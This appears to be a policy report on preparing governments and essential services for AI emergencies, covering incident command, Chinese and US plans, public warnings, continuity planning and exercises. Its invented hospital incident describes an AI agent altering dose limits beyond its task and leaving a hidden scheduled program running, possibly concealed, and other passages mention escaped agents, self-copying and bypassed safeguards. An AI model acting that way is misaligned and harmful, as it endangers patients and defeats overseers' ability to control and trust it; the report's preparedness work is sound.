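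ISO 22320, the international standard for incident management, has nearly the same functions but is looser, so it suits countries with their own traditions of command. Its 2018 edition is guidance for organisations of any size. Responders observe, share information, assess the situation and forecast how it will develop, then plan, decide, act and check the results. In an AI emergency, they are probably most likely to skip the forecast. Hydrologists can predict how high a river will be in six hours, but somebody has to think to ask what an AI agent could reach in that time with the passwords it already has.

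The main American guidance on cyber incidents is SP 800-61, from the standards agency NIST. The previous edition described a cycle: prepare; detect and analyse; contain, eradicate and recover; then learn. Revision 3, from April 2025, instead makes incident response part of six continuing functions of cyber risk management: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST argues that incidents are now frequent and recovery can take months, so an organisation can't wait until the end to learn from them. Revision 3 leaves the technical steps to other documents because those steps change too quickly, and it doesn't include instructions for stopping an escaped agent. But an organisation that follows it should already know who can declare an incident, which systems and suppliers it depends on, and how to preserve evidence.

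The NIST guidance covers events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or that break the law or a security policy. An AI agent that breaks into a company clearly fits this definition, but a medical chatbot that recommends dangerous doses may not, because its software is working and nobody has tampered with it. The Incident Command System works the same way whatever the cause of an incident, so it is the better basis for a national plan, and technical teams can use the NIST guidance within it.

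### What to add for AI

AI emergencies call for a shorter planning cycle, but command, logistics, finance and shift handovers need no changes. The attack on Hugging Face moved so fast that a 12-hour plan would have been out of date before anyone finished writing it. The commander should start with cycles of about two hours and let the operations staff take some steps without asking, such as cancelling stolen passwords. If planning takes 45 minutes, it uses 38% of the senior staff's time in a two-hour cycle but only 6% in a 12-hour one, so the commander should lengthen the cycle as soon as events slow down.

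The Incident Command System already has a place for technical specialists, usually in the planning section. An AI emergency needs at least one specialist who understands how models behave and another who knows how companies run them, including the accounts, servers and permissions involved. Covering both jobs around the clock in 12-hour shifts takes four people. Many countries don't have four to spare, so they should arrange to borrow some from universities or another country's AI institute, and settle security clearances and conflicts of interest beforehand. The specialists should advise the commander, not replace them, because stopping a model may be technically easy but disastrous for patients whose care depends on it.

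The developer's role is harder to decide. Its engineers know the most about the model and may be the only people who can stop it, but the company may also be at fault and worried about lawsuits. Fire services have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a chemical plant burns, the owner's engineers tell the fire chief what is in the tanks, but the chief decides when it is safe to go back in. An AI developer should likewise send an engineer who has the authority to stop its systems and works with the liaison officer, but has no command role. If the developer reports that every copy of an agent has stopped, the planning section should check this against the cloud providers' records.

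Responders also need to know exactly which model was running. Developers often update a model without changing the name that customers see, so a hospital may not know that its software behaved differently because the model had changed. A useful record would include the exact version, the standing instructions, the tools and permissions, the safety filters and the time of every change, so that somebody could rebuild the system as it was at a particular minute. For an open-weight model, a short code calculated from the file can identify the version. Because developers retire old versions, the liaison officer should first ask the developer to keep them.

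Emergency services already respond before anyone has proved the cause. Firefighters, for example, put out a fire before investigators decide whether it was arson. Water works in either case, but the right way to contain an AI emergency can depend on the cause. The planning section should therefore keep a list of possible causes and assign one person to test each. For a payments outage, the list might include an intruder, a faulty update and an AI agent. Suspending the agent's account is a good early step because it causes little disruption and would help if the agent was responsible or if an intruder was using its account. Moving payments to a backup processor would help in all three cases unless the backup uses the same agent, so someone has to check this before making the switch.

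### China's plan and its guide

China's emergency documents cover AI more than most countries' do, but less than people often claim. The national emergency plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full in February 2025, sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social security events such as terrorism. It gives examples of each, but does not list AI as one. "AI security" appears only in a list of things officials should monitor, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual movements in finance.

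*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) interprets the listing as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. That may be right about their intention, but an instruction to watch for a danger doesn't specify who responds to it. Grundy and Sadler's claim that China has a national plan for an AI crisis is therefore overstated.

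The plan assigns leadership by type of event. The party's cyberspace office coordinates the response to cybersecurity and data incidents, the National Health Commission handles health emergencies, and the emergency management ministry deals with natural disasters and industrial accidents. The cyberspace office would presumably lead the response to an AI agent hacking companies, but several bodies could lead if an AI failure hit hospitals and factories together. China's leadership can set up a new command body for such a case, but doing so could take up the most critical hours of the response.

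Other countries should copy two of the plan's general rules. Officials must immediately report any event that could become a major one, whatever its current level, and should escalate the response decisively for unlikely but very dangerous events. Both rules would help with escaped AI agents, because such incidents start near the bottom of most severity scales.

The response guide for generative AI services is much more specific. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards body, adopted it on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. It has four phases, which closely follow those in the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), the country's emergency response law:

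- *Preparedness.* Providers form a response team, write plans for each type and level of incident, and hold training and drills.
- *Monitoring and early warning.* They watch the model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic, with automatic alerts.
- *Response.* They assess the incident, activate a plan, investigate, contain the problem, and test the service before restoring it. Containment can mean suspending the service or retraining the model.
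- *Review and improvement.* They audit what happened and update their plans and training.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists ten categories of incident, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. Providers rank an incident on four levels by the importance of the affected service and data, the business loss and the harm to society. Level 1 is the worst, the reverse of the American cyber scale. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as one of level 2. Providers report incidents at levels 1 to 3 immediately. Morgan Lewis' *China issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework* (2025) describes separate rules that require all network operators to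 report within four hours any cyber incident above a set threshold, such as a leak of more than 1 million people's personal information.

The guide doesn't cover loss of control, and it addresses dangerous misuse only through brief references to cyberattacks. It is also written mainly for companies that offer a service, so it is poorly suited to models that a developer is testing internally or open-weight models that people run on their own machines. The gap on loss of control may close, since China's AI regulator had flagged those risks by September 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

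China's handling of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through companies and local governments in early 2026, may be a better guide to what the country would do in practice. The national cyber response team warned that the agent might misunderstand its users and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor their agents and shut down any that misbehaved. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this was far from a catastrophe, but officials acted before anyone had proved serious harm. They did so by giving orders to users, whom they could reach more easily than the people who maintain open-source software.

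Zhang and colleagues also suggest measures for each phase of a response. For example, cloud companies could watch for signs that a model is copying itself, and developers could suspend even their own staff's access to a dangerous model. But their main proposal is to make developers set capability thresholds and commit to safeguards at each one. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, and say they are less interested in fire escapes, which in this comparison would include a national emergency plan. Most of their paper is therefore about reducing the need for such a plan.

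### Who leads in the United States

In 2024 the US government had almost no specific preparations for an AI emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* examined how the government would handle three hypothetical crises: an AI system escapes control, a foreign power steals a model, and users bypass a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. In the first, a company's research speeds up tenfold after it lets its model do much of the work. A few alarmed employees could warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

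The study recommends measures that were missing, including a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular government interviews with developers' employees, inspectors inside companies, plans for specific scenarios, drills, and a clear division of work between agencies. The government's National Preparedness Report didn't mention AI risks. The escape scenario depends on the disputed assumption that AI could suddenly speed up its own development, but nearly all of the recommendations would be worth adopting even if that assumption is wrong. In 2025 Somani and colleagues still found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response.

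In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed adding AI to existing cyber arrangements. CISA would revise its incident playbooks, the step-by-step procedures for civilian federal agencies, and require security chiefs to consult their agencies' AI officers. NIST would help bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. These changes are sensible and not very difficult, but CISA doesn't appear to have published a revised playbook by early December 2026. The voluntary guidance that three federal agencies issued in October is mostly about what developers should report and record.

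In November 2026 Newsweek reported on federal planning for a "black-level" cyberattack. Two Greek accounts of the article, Enikos' *ΗΠΑ* and HuffPost Greece's *Τρόμος για κυβερνοεπίθεση που μπορεί να παραλύσει τις ΗΠΑ*, make clear that the plan is the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* of 2016, with a draft update from December 2024. Black is the colour of level 5 on the cyber severity scale. Public comments on the draft closed in February 2025, and the update was apparently still a draft when Newsweek wrote about it.

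The draft US National Cyber Incident Response Plan covers incidents at level 2 and above, and CISA stresses that it is not a step-by-step manual, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. It divides the work into four parts: asset response, threat response, intelligence support and the affected organisation's own response, according to Nextgov's *CISA issues updated draft of national cyber incident response plan* (2024). Under the 2016 presidential directive, CISA leads on helping victims, the FBI on pursuing attackers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence.

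An AI developer whose agent has escaped doesn't fit any of the four parts, because the developer isn't the victim and the FBI may find no criminal to pursue. The obvious fix is to add a fifth part, developer response, with one agency in charge of dealing with the company.

The plan has another weakness, even for ordinary cyberattacks, because the main body for coordinating agencies forms only when officials rate an incident "significant". *Who is in charge of cyber incidence response in the homeland*, published by the US Army War College, looked at three incidents with nationwide effects and found that two never met that threshold, which badly hampered coordination. Escaped AI agents that have done little damage would probably fall below that threshold too.

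President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, at its head. No public document puts the Force in charge during an AI emergency. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. Its charter also includes reviewing how the government learns of incidents and recommending ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. The other leaders Trump named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none of them runs CISA, the FBI or the federal disaster agency. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national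 intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

Clayton still seems to expect an active role. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he describes incident reporting and joint response by government and industry as a central priority. He also said that after Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications to the State Department, "we immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations patch their systems. That instruction was reasonable, but in a faster incident CISA and the FBI might give the same engineers different ones.

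For now, CISA, the FBI and Clayton's intelligence office would lead the response to an AI-driven cyberattack, and the health department would probably lead if the harm were medical. The Force is best placed to deal with the developers, because it reports to the president and chief executives will take its calls. The Force should claim that role in its report and leave command of the response to the agencies with staff on duty at night.

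### Warning the public

Whoever leads the response must tell the public what to do, possibly while forged messages give conflicting instructions. A good warning states who is speaking, what is happening, where, what people should do and when the next update will come. It doesn't need to explain the cause. "Card payments are failing across the country. Shops can still take cash. Next update at 4 p.m." is useful whether or not an AI agent caused the failures, and officials won't have to retract it if their first theory is wrong.

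Now that anyone can forge a recording of a minister, making genuine messages easy to check is more practical than expecting people to spot a good fake by listening closely. Officials should use the same words on television, radio, phones and one permanent web page, and publish at announced times, so that an "urgent update" at another time looks suspicious. Broadcasters need a number to ring to check a recording before they air it. The government should also tell people well before any emergency that its alerts will never ask for a password or a payment.

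A phone alert doesn't prove that an emergency is real, because it can be faked or sent by mistake. In 2019 researchers at the University of Colorado showed that a few portable transmitters could send fake presidential alerts to most of the phones in a stadium. In January 2018 officials in Hawaii mistakenly sent a warning of a missile attack and took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because they had never prepared one. Every alert template should come with a template for cancelling the alert.

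Officials can't answer every rumour, and answering an obscure one spreads it. They should respond when a false message could lead people to do something dangerous or overwhelm a service. The reply should start with the correct action ("Keep taking your medicine") and mention the false message only briefly.

Under China's national plan, officials should publish brief facts promptly, normally hold a first press conference within 24 hours of a serious event, and correct false or incomplete information. The brief facts matter more than the press conference, since a forged video can reach millions of people in an hour. A government can also use the duty to correct false information as an excuse to deny true reports that embarrass it, so a correction should include evidence that outsiders can check. The plan also has officials use gongs, whistles and home visits to warn people whom electronic messages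 miss. These old methods may be the plan's most useful ones for AI emergencies, because no AI system can fake a home visit from a local official whom people know.

Warnings must also convey how serious the danger is. On 2 December 2026 the US government urged essential industries to strengthen their systems against AI-enabled attacks, but said advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (The Blaze, *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems*, 2026). A statement like that lets companies prepare without alarming everyone else.

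### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose 140 hospitals in a country of 20 million people use the same prescribing software, which warns doctors when a dose is above a set limit. The supplier maintains the software overnight using an AI agent built on a foreign developer's model. One Friday evening, an engineer asks the agent to reduce unnecessary warnings.

| Hour | What responders know | Decision | Owner |
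|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At 2 a.m. on Saturday, a pharmacist finds that the limit for insulin is ten times too high | Check every dose by hand and call the supplier | Hospital's duty manager |
| 1 | A second hospital has the same fault, and the supplier calls the emergency contact point | Wake the AI specialist; bring in the health ministry and the cyber agency | Duty officer |
| 2 | The danger is medical and the cause is unknown | Make the health ministry the lead agency, with a cyber deputy | Health ministry's on-call director, who becomes incident commander |
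| 3 | The agent or an intruder could be responsible | Copy the logs, then suspend the agent and change its passwords | Supplier's head of operations |
| 4 | All 140 hospitals may have wrong limits | Tell them to check high-risk doses by hand | National chief pharmacist |
| 6 | The agent moved to a new version of the model at 10 p.m. on Friday | Preserve both versions and their logs | Developer's on-call engineer |
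| 9 | A forged recording of the health minister tells diabetics to stop taking insulin | Warn the public | Incident commander, advised by the public information officer |
| 14 | The first commander has worked for 12 hours | Approve a 12-hour plan and hand over to a deputy | Incident commander |
| 19 | The limits change again, although the agent is suspended | Disconnect the supplier from every hospital | Incident commander |
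| 22 | Engineers find a small program, written by the agent, that runs at 9 p.m. each day | Copy it, remove it and search for others | Cyber agency's operations chief |
| 26 | Hospitals in two other countries use the same software | Alert both governments | Head of the lead agency, through the contact point |
| 36 | Tests point to the new version of the model | Withdraw that version from medical work | Developer, at the commander's request |
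| 48 | The supplier has clean limits from before Friday night | Restore five hospitals, then the rest | Each hospital's chief pharmacist |
| 72 | Two evenings have passed with no further changes | End the national response and start the investigation | Incident commander |

The decision at hour 3 doesn't need proof, because suspending the agent has no downside for the hospitals that night. The supplier agrees at once, so nobody needs emergency powers. If it had refused, the commander would have had to ask a minister for an order. A government lawyer should be on the call by hour 2 in case that happens.

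At hour 9 the public information officer would prefer to say the recording is forged without mentioning the hospitals. But by then thousands of staff are checking doses by hand, and the story will be out by lunchtime. The commander approves a message that starts "Keep taking your insulin", calls the recording false, and adds that hospitals are double-checking doses because of a software fault. The message doesn't mention AI or name the developer.

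The worst moment comes at hour 19, when the agent appears to have escaped and to be still working from somewhere else. The commander disconnects the supplier, even though every hospital also loses its warnings about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, because a system that someone or something is still altering may be worse than none. Three hours later, engineers discover that the agent isn't running. An ordinary scheduled program it left behind had kept working after the agent stopped. Responders who suspend an AI agent should always search for anything it has set running.

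To find the cause, the AI specialists run Friday's task 20 times on each version of the model, using a copy of the system. The new version raises the dose limits in seven runs and the old one in none. If the two versions were equally likely to do this, the chance that all seven cases came from the new one would be about 0.4%. This is good evidence against the new version and enough to justify withdrawing it from medical work. It doesn't rule out an intruder who also tampered with the agent's instructions, so the cyber agency keeps investigating.

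The commander ends the response at hour 72, after two evenings without a change. Because the hidden program ran at 9 p.m., those evenings are better evidence than two quiet days would be. The investigators still have to establish whether the agent concealed the program or just failed to mention it. That could take months, and the developer keeps the new version out of hospitals until they finish.

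## Keeping essential services running when AI fails or is switched off

In the invented prescribing incident, the engineers hunting for a hidden program were doing incident management, which deals with the cause of a disruption. Meanwhile, thousands of hospital staff kept the service going by checking doses by hand, which is business continuity. ISO 22301, the international standard on business continuity, defines it as the capability to keep delivering products and services "within acceptable time frames at predefined capacity" during a disruption (ISO, 2019). An organisation therefore has to decide in advance how long it can go without a service and how much of that service is enough.

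Continuity plans also affect when an incident commander can justify switching off an AI system. If hospitals can manage without the system for a few days, switching it off by mistake does much less harm, so the commander can act on weaker evidence.

### The method

The core of ISO 22301 is an impact analysis, which The Art of Service's *ISO 22301:2019 8.2.2* paraphrases. Together with the steps that follow it in the standard, the method is roughly:

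1. List the activities that the organisation's services depend on.
2. Estimate how the harm grows the longer each activity stops, and fix the point at which it becomes unacceptable.
3. Set a recovery time that falls before that point, and a minimum level of service to reach by then.
4. Choose a fallback, and identify the staff, equipment and suppliers it needs.
5. Write the plan, exercise it and correct what went wrong.

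PECB's *Key definitions used in ISO 22301 and ISO 22313* gives the examples of a bank that decides it can tolerate losing online payments for at most 12 hours, and a phone company that aims to provide half its normal capacity for calls and texts during a network failure.

Business continuity planning is mostly the same whatever caused the disruption. NHS England's *Business Continuity Management Toolkit* (2023) points out that a hospital that can't use a building has the same problem whether the building burned down or flooded. But the cause matters if the fallback is another AI system, because that system might have the same fault or be covered by the same government order.

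### A hospital that depends on a hosted model

Suppose an emergency department uses a model that runs on a supplier's servers to sort arriving patients by urgency. On a busy day, 15 patients arrive each hour. The model suggests a category for each patient, and one nurse checks each suggestion in three minutes. Without the model, a nurse needs ten minutes per patient.

The managers decide that nobody should wait more than 30 minutes for triage, since some patients who walk in are having heart attacks. This limit is strict but not unusual, as Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust's *BIA Template* (2022) has a top class for activities that staff must resume within an hour. The managers set a recovery time of 20 minutes: five to notice the failure, five to decide, and ten to fetch paper forms and move nurses from other work. As a minimum service, staff give every patient an urgency category, without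 the model's extra suggestions about tests.

A nurse working by hand can triage six patients an hour, so the department needs three nurses instead of one. Five patients are waiting when the three start. The figures in the table apply if patients keep arriving at the same rate and nurses see them in order.

| Nurses who can triage by hand | Wait for a patient who arrives 1 hour after the failure | Wait for a patient who arrives 4 hours after |
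|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 minutes | None |
| 2 | 35 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 1 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 6 hours 20 minutes |

With three nurses, the queue clears two hours after the failure. With two, the hospital exceeds its own limit within the first hour, and the queue keeps growing until the model is working again or fewer patients arrive.

To staff three round-the-clock triage posts at about six people each, a hospital needs about 18 nurses who can triage by hand. Suppose it had 40 when it bought an AI triage model. If 15% of them leave each year and their replacements learn to triage only with the model, fewer than 18 remain after five years. The hospital then has too few nurses to switch to manual triage as its plan requires, even though nobody decided to give up that fallback.

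The hospital could prevent this by turning the model off for one 12-hour shift a month. With three nurses on each of these shifts, each of the 18 would get two turns a year. Each shift would need two extra nurses, which adds up to 288 hours of work a year and would cost about £10,000 at £35 an hour. The shifts would also show whether the 20-minute switch is realistic.

The plan needs a different trigger for a model that is running but wrong, because no alarm sounds. One option is to monitor how often nurses reject its triage suggestions. If they normally reject 5%, they will reject about three in a four-hour period with 60 patients. Nine or more rejections would happen by chance only about once in 350 such periods, so the hospital should switch to manual triage when it sees nine and investigate afterwards. This works only while nurses can recognise a bad suggestion, and relying on the model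 weakens that ability.

### When everyone has the same supplier

The hospital's plan looks weaker when its neighbours use the same model. Suppose six hospitals in a region each need three nurses to triage by hand, but have only two on shift who can do it. If one hospital loses its connection to the model, it can borrow a nurse from a neighbour or ask ambulances to go elsewhere. If the supplier fails, all six must triage by hand at once. They need 18 nurses and have 12, so no neighbour can help. Each plan may have passed its audit because each counted on the same spare nurses.

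A backup model from a second company can give much less protection if both companies rent servers in the same cloud region. Suppose each model is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. If the failures are independent, both models are down together for only 13 minutes a year. But if failures of a shared cloud region account for 0.1 of the 0.5 percentage points, both are down together for about nine hours a year, around 40 times as long. A hospital that uses both models may not know that they share a region, because its contracts are with the AI companies and not with the cloud provider.

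A British hospital's fallback could easily depend on a cloud region in Virginia, and cloud regions do fail. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's region in northern Virginia disrupted services for about 15 hours. Two automated programs had interfered with each other and left the internet address of a widely used database service blank. Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, received more than 17 million user reports of problems at more than 3,500 companies. Customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain had trouble reaching their accounts, and Perplexity, an AI search service, stopped working.

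The hospital's best protection is a fallback that shares nothing with the main system. Paper and trained nurses meet that standard. A small open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would too. It might do a worse job, but it would keep working if the internet went down. The hospital would still need to test it before using it with patients.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A fallback that would survive any cloud outage can still fail if a government orders a model shut down, because the order may cover the model wherever it runs. Engineers can't repair this kind of disruption, which lasts until officials lift the order. Sector plans (the emergency plans for services such as health, energy and finance) should list such an order as a cause of disruption, alongside power cuts and cyberattacks. The US government provided a real example in June 2026.

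At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most advanced model, and Fable 5 was a public version with extra safeguards, especially against hacking.

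The government acted because a trusted partner had told it of a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic thought the response was disproportionate. It said the technique had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It also said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

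The Commerce Department made the decision and told Anthropic in a private letter. The letter required the company to get permission before giving any foreign national access, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The department probably used its power under export control law to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, though Anthropic's statement mentions only "national security authorities". Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model.

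Everybody lost access to both models, although the order allowed Americans to keep using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggested that companies consider whether they need controls on the nationality of AI users. Such controls might help an American hospital in a similar case, although it would still have to withdraw the model from its foreign nurses. They would do almost nothing for a hospital in Manchester or Melbourne, where nearly all the staff are foreign nationals under US law.

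The government let a few approved organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored general access on 1 July.

Anthropic's other models kept running in the meantime, so the easiest option for users was to switch to an older Claude model, though they could also go to a competitor. No published figures appear to show how many switched, how long it took or whether any essential service suffered. Fable 5 had been on the market for only a few days, so few hospitals or banks could have come to depend on it. A similar order against a model that had been in use for two years would probably do far more damage.

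Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that access also had to be restored on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, so buying the model through a second cloud would not have helped. Switching developers might not have fully solved the problem either, because during the same weeks OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model, at the US government's request, to partners the government had approved. Competing companies can have independent technical failures and still be subject to the same government, so a foreign health service that wants an independent fallback may need one outside the United States.

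The hospital would have struggled to sustain its triage plan through this kind of suspension. The order gave no notice, which the hospital could handle because its plan allows 20 minutes to switch. But it would then have needed three nurses instead of one for 18 days, without knowing when the suspension would end. Two extra nurses around the clock comes to 864 hours of work, three times what the monthly practice shifts use in a year. A better plan would use manual triage for the first few days while staff tested an older model, then move to that model. The move would be much faster if the hospital had already tested the older model on its own records.

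Returning to a restored AI model also has risks. Fable 5 returned with new, government-approved safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal. A safeguard that blocks questions about dangerous biology might also block some questions about infections, so a hospital should test the restored model as if it were new.

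Governments can make their own orders less disruptive. An official who restricts a model could let hospitals keep using it for a week while they switch to another, unless the hospitals' use is itself the danger. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the June order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model, so there was no established practice to follow, but governments could establish one before the next order.

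### What finance, energy and health rules already require

Essential services already have continuity duties, and some of these apply to AI suppliers without mentioning them.

| Rules | Main continuity duties | Do they cover AI suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| Finance: the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Impact analysis; continuity plans tested at least once a year; exit plans for services that support critical functions | Yes, as suppliers of digital services |
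| Energy: North American grid standards | A backup for the main control centres that takes over within two hours, tested every year | Mostly only if they supply the grid's own control systems |
| Energy: the EU's NIS2 directive | Backups, disaster recovery, crisis management and supplier security | Yes, in general terms, if they supply the company directly |
| Health: NHS England's standards | Continuity plans, reviewed every year; checks on suppliers' own continuity | Not by name |

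DORA is the most useful of these for AI. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, and its definition of a digital service is broad enough to include a hosted model. A bank must keep a register of its contracts for such services and consider whether it depends too heavily on one supplier. Regulators collect the registers, so they could count how many banks would lose fraud detection if a particular AI developer's service failed, which no hospital regulator can do as easily.

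European supervisors can also oversee suppliers directly if they designate them as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the big cloud providers but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Leaving those developers out was reasonable at the time, but the supervisors should reconsider as more banks rely on two or three of them for important work.

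DORA's requirement for exit plans is broad enough to cover a shutdown order. But companies usually write these plans for an orderly move to another supplier over several months, and Anthropic's customers got no notice. Regulators should ask banks to show what they would do if their main AI model suddenly became unavailable on a Friday evening.

The North American grid standards cover fewer suppliers than NIS2 but are more demanding, because they set a recovery time. NIS2 sets none, so two energy companies could both comply and still have very different levels of protection. Engineers wrote the grid standards with the loss of a building or its equipment in mind. If both control centres use the same hosted model to forecast demand and that model fails, moving to the backup centre doesn't restore the forecast.

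The Civil Contingencies Act and the Health and Care Act 2022 require all NHS organisations in England to have continuity arrangements. NHS England tells them to plan for several failures at once, including the failure of a large provider. Its optional toolkit suggests using questionnaires and audits to check suppliers. One hospital trust, County Durham and Darlington, conducts 12 continuity audits a year inside and outside the organisation.

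A questionnaire is a good start, but the hospital should update it to ask which AI model the supplier uses, which cloud region it runs in, what the supplier would switch to if it lost the model, and how long the switch would take. NHS England also wants organisations to share information about critical suppliers with their partners, so that a region can see what it would lose if one failed. A minister could use the same information to see which hospitals depend on a model before ordering anyone to switch it off.

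### RAND's case for resilience

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should treat resilience as a way to get ahead in AI. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex system of closely dependent parts combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone understands them. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common because the agents act quickly inside systems that are already complex.

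He argues that if accidents are inevitable, the important measure is AI's benefit minus the damage accidents cause. A country that adopts advanced AI later but handles accidents better could therefore overtake an earlier adopter. In his illustration, the later adopter eventually does so even though its accident costs are only 5% lower.

That result depends heavily on the cost of accidents. Suppose the leader gains 100 a year from AI and loses 90 to accidents, and the latecomer starts three years behind. The leader is then 30 ahead, and the latecomer closes the gap by 4.5 a year, catching up in about seven years. If accidents cost only 10 a year, the leader is 270 ahead and the latecomer needs 540 years. Jackson says that observed incidents have caused fairly modest damage so far, so on present evidence resilience probably won't decide an international race. The calculation also leaves out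 the cost of resilience. In the first case, a latecomer that spent more than 4.5 a year on resilience would never catch up.

The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the race. Jackson wants businesses to include AI failures in their continuity plans, and infrastructure operators to keep other means of communication and the ability to work manually. Data centres should be able to isolate one customer's AI system without closing the building. Many of these measures would also help with storms and ordinary software failures.

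In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair the machines by hand. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for US companies and about $13 billion worldwide. A bad update to a widely used AI agent could spread in the same way, although the CrowdStrike failure was neither an AI accident nor a cloud outage.

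Jackson acknowledges that fallbacks can be expensive to maintain, but he gives no total for the measures he recommends. Costs would vary enormously between sectors. Monthly manual shifts in the emergency departments of 140 hospitals, at £10,000 a year per hospital, would cost £1.4 million a year, which is trivial for a national health service. A second set of AI servers for those hospitals could cost many times as much, and an electricity company that has redesigned its control room around AI might have to rebuild its old one. Fallbacks are cheapest while the staff and equipment that predate the AI are still in place, so the best time to decide which to keep is when an organisation buys the AI system.

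Jackson also warns that businesses may underinvest because their neighbours' weaknesses can still hurt them. The six hospitals have a similar problem. A hospital that trains a third nurse for each shift pays the whole cost, but neighbours that can borrow the nurse share the benefit. If managers decide alone, most will train too few nurses, so the health ministry should set a minimum number and pay for the practice shifts.

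## Testing the plan

A hospital that runs one shift a month without its triage model tests one fallback, but the rest of a national plan needs testing too. Phone numbers change, lawyers leave, and suppliers move to new cloud regions without telling their customers, so a plan that works now may fail within months.

### Four tests

The easiest test to run is an unannounced call to the emergency contact point. A tester rings at 3 a.m. on a Sunday with an invented report and says at once that it is an exercise. The duty officer then follows the usual procedure, up to finding someone at a named developer who could suspend an account. The tester times each step, because an answered call shows little about whether the rest of the procedure works.

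One successful test call is weak evidence that the chain of calls works. If the chain fails one night in ten, four quarterly tests will all succeed about 66% of the time. A government would need 22 tests to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure, which would take more than five years with quarterly tests and less than two with monthly calls at random hours.

In a legal walk-through, lawyers get a scenario and a deadline, and have to draft the actual order. They should already know from a powers review which law to use, but drafting exposes problems that a review can miss. For example, the developer's local subsidiary may employ only sales staff and have no control over the model. An engineer at a data centre then reads the draft and explains what they would switch off. If they would switch off the whole building, the order is too broad and the lawyers need to revise it. The exercise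 might take six people a day, and it leaves the government with a draft it can use.

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would run the response talk through an invented crisis while a facilitator feeds them news. It is the best way to discover that two agencies both think they are in charge, or that neither does. It is a poor test of physical actions, such as disconnecting a supplier, because participants only have to say they have done them.

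A live switch to manual operation is the only one of these tests that shows whether a service can cope without the model. It will reveal problems such as missing paper forms, an expired password on the backup system or a nurse who has never sorted patients by hand. It could also hurt someone, so managers should start on a quiet shift with extra staff, and agree beforehand when they would turn the model back on. An electricity company could start by having staff forecast demand by hand for a day while it still relies on the model's forecasts. Nobody should release a real AI agent into live systems to make an exercise more realistic, since the attack on Hugging Face began as a test.

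### What governments and researchers have tried

The US government held its first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies met at a Microsoft building in Virginia and spent four hours working through a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The stated objectives mostly concerned sharing information and improving organisations' own response plans, which was a reasonable place to start in 2024. The objectives didn't include stopping a model that its developer had lost control of.

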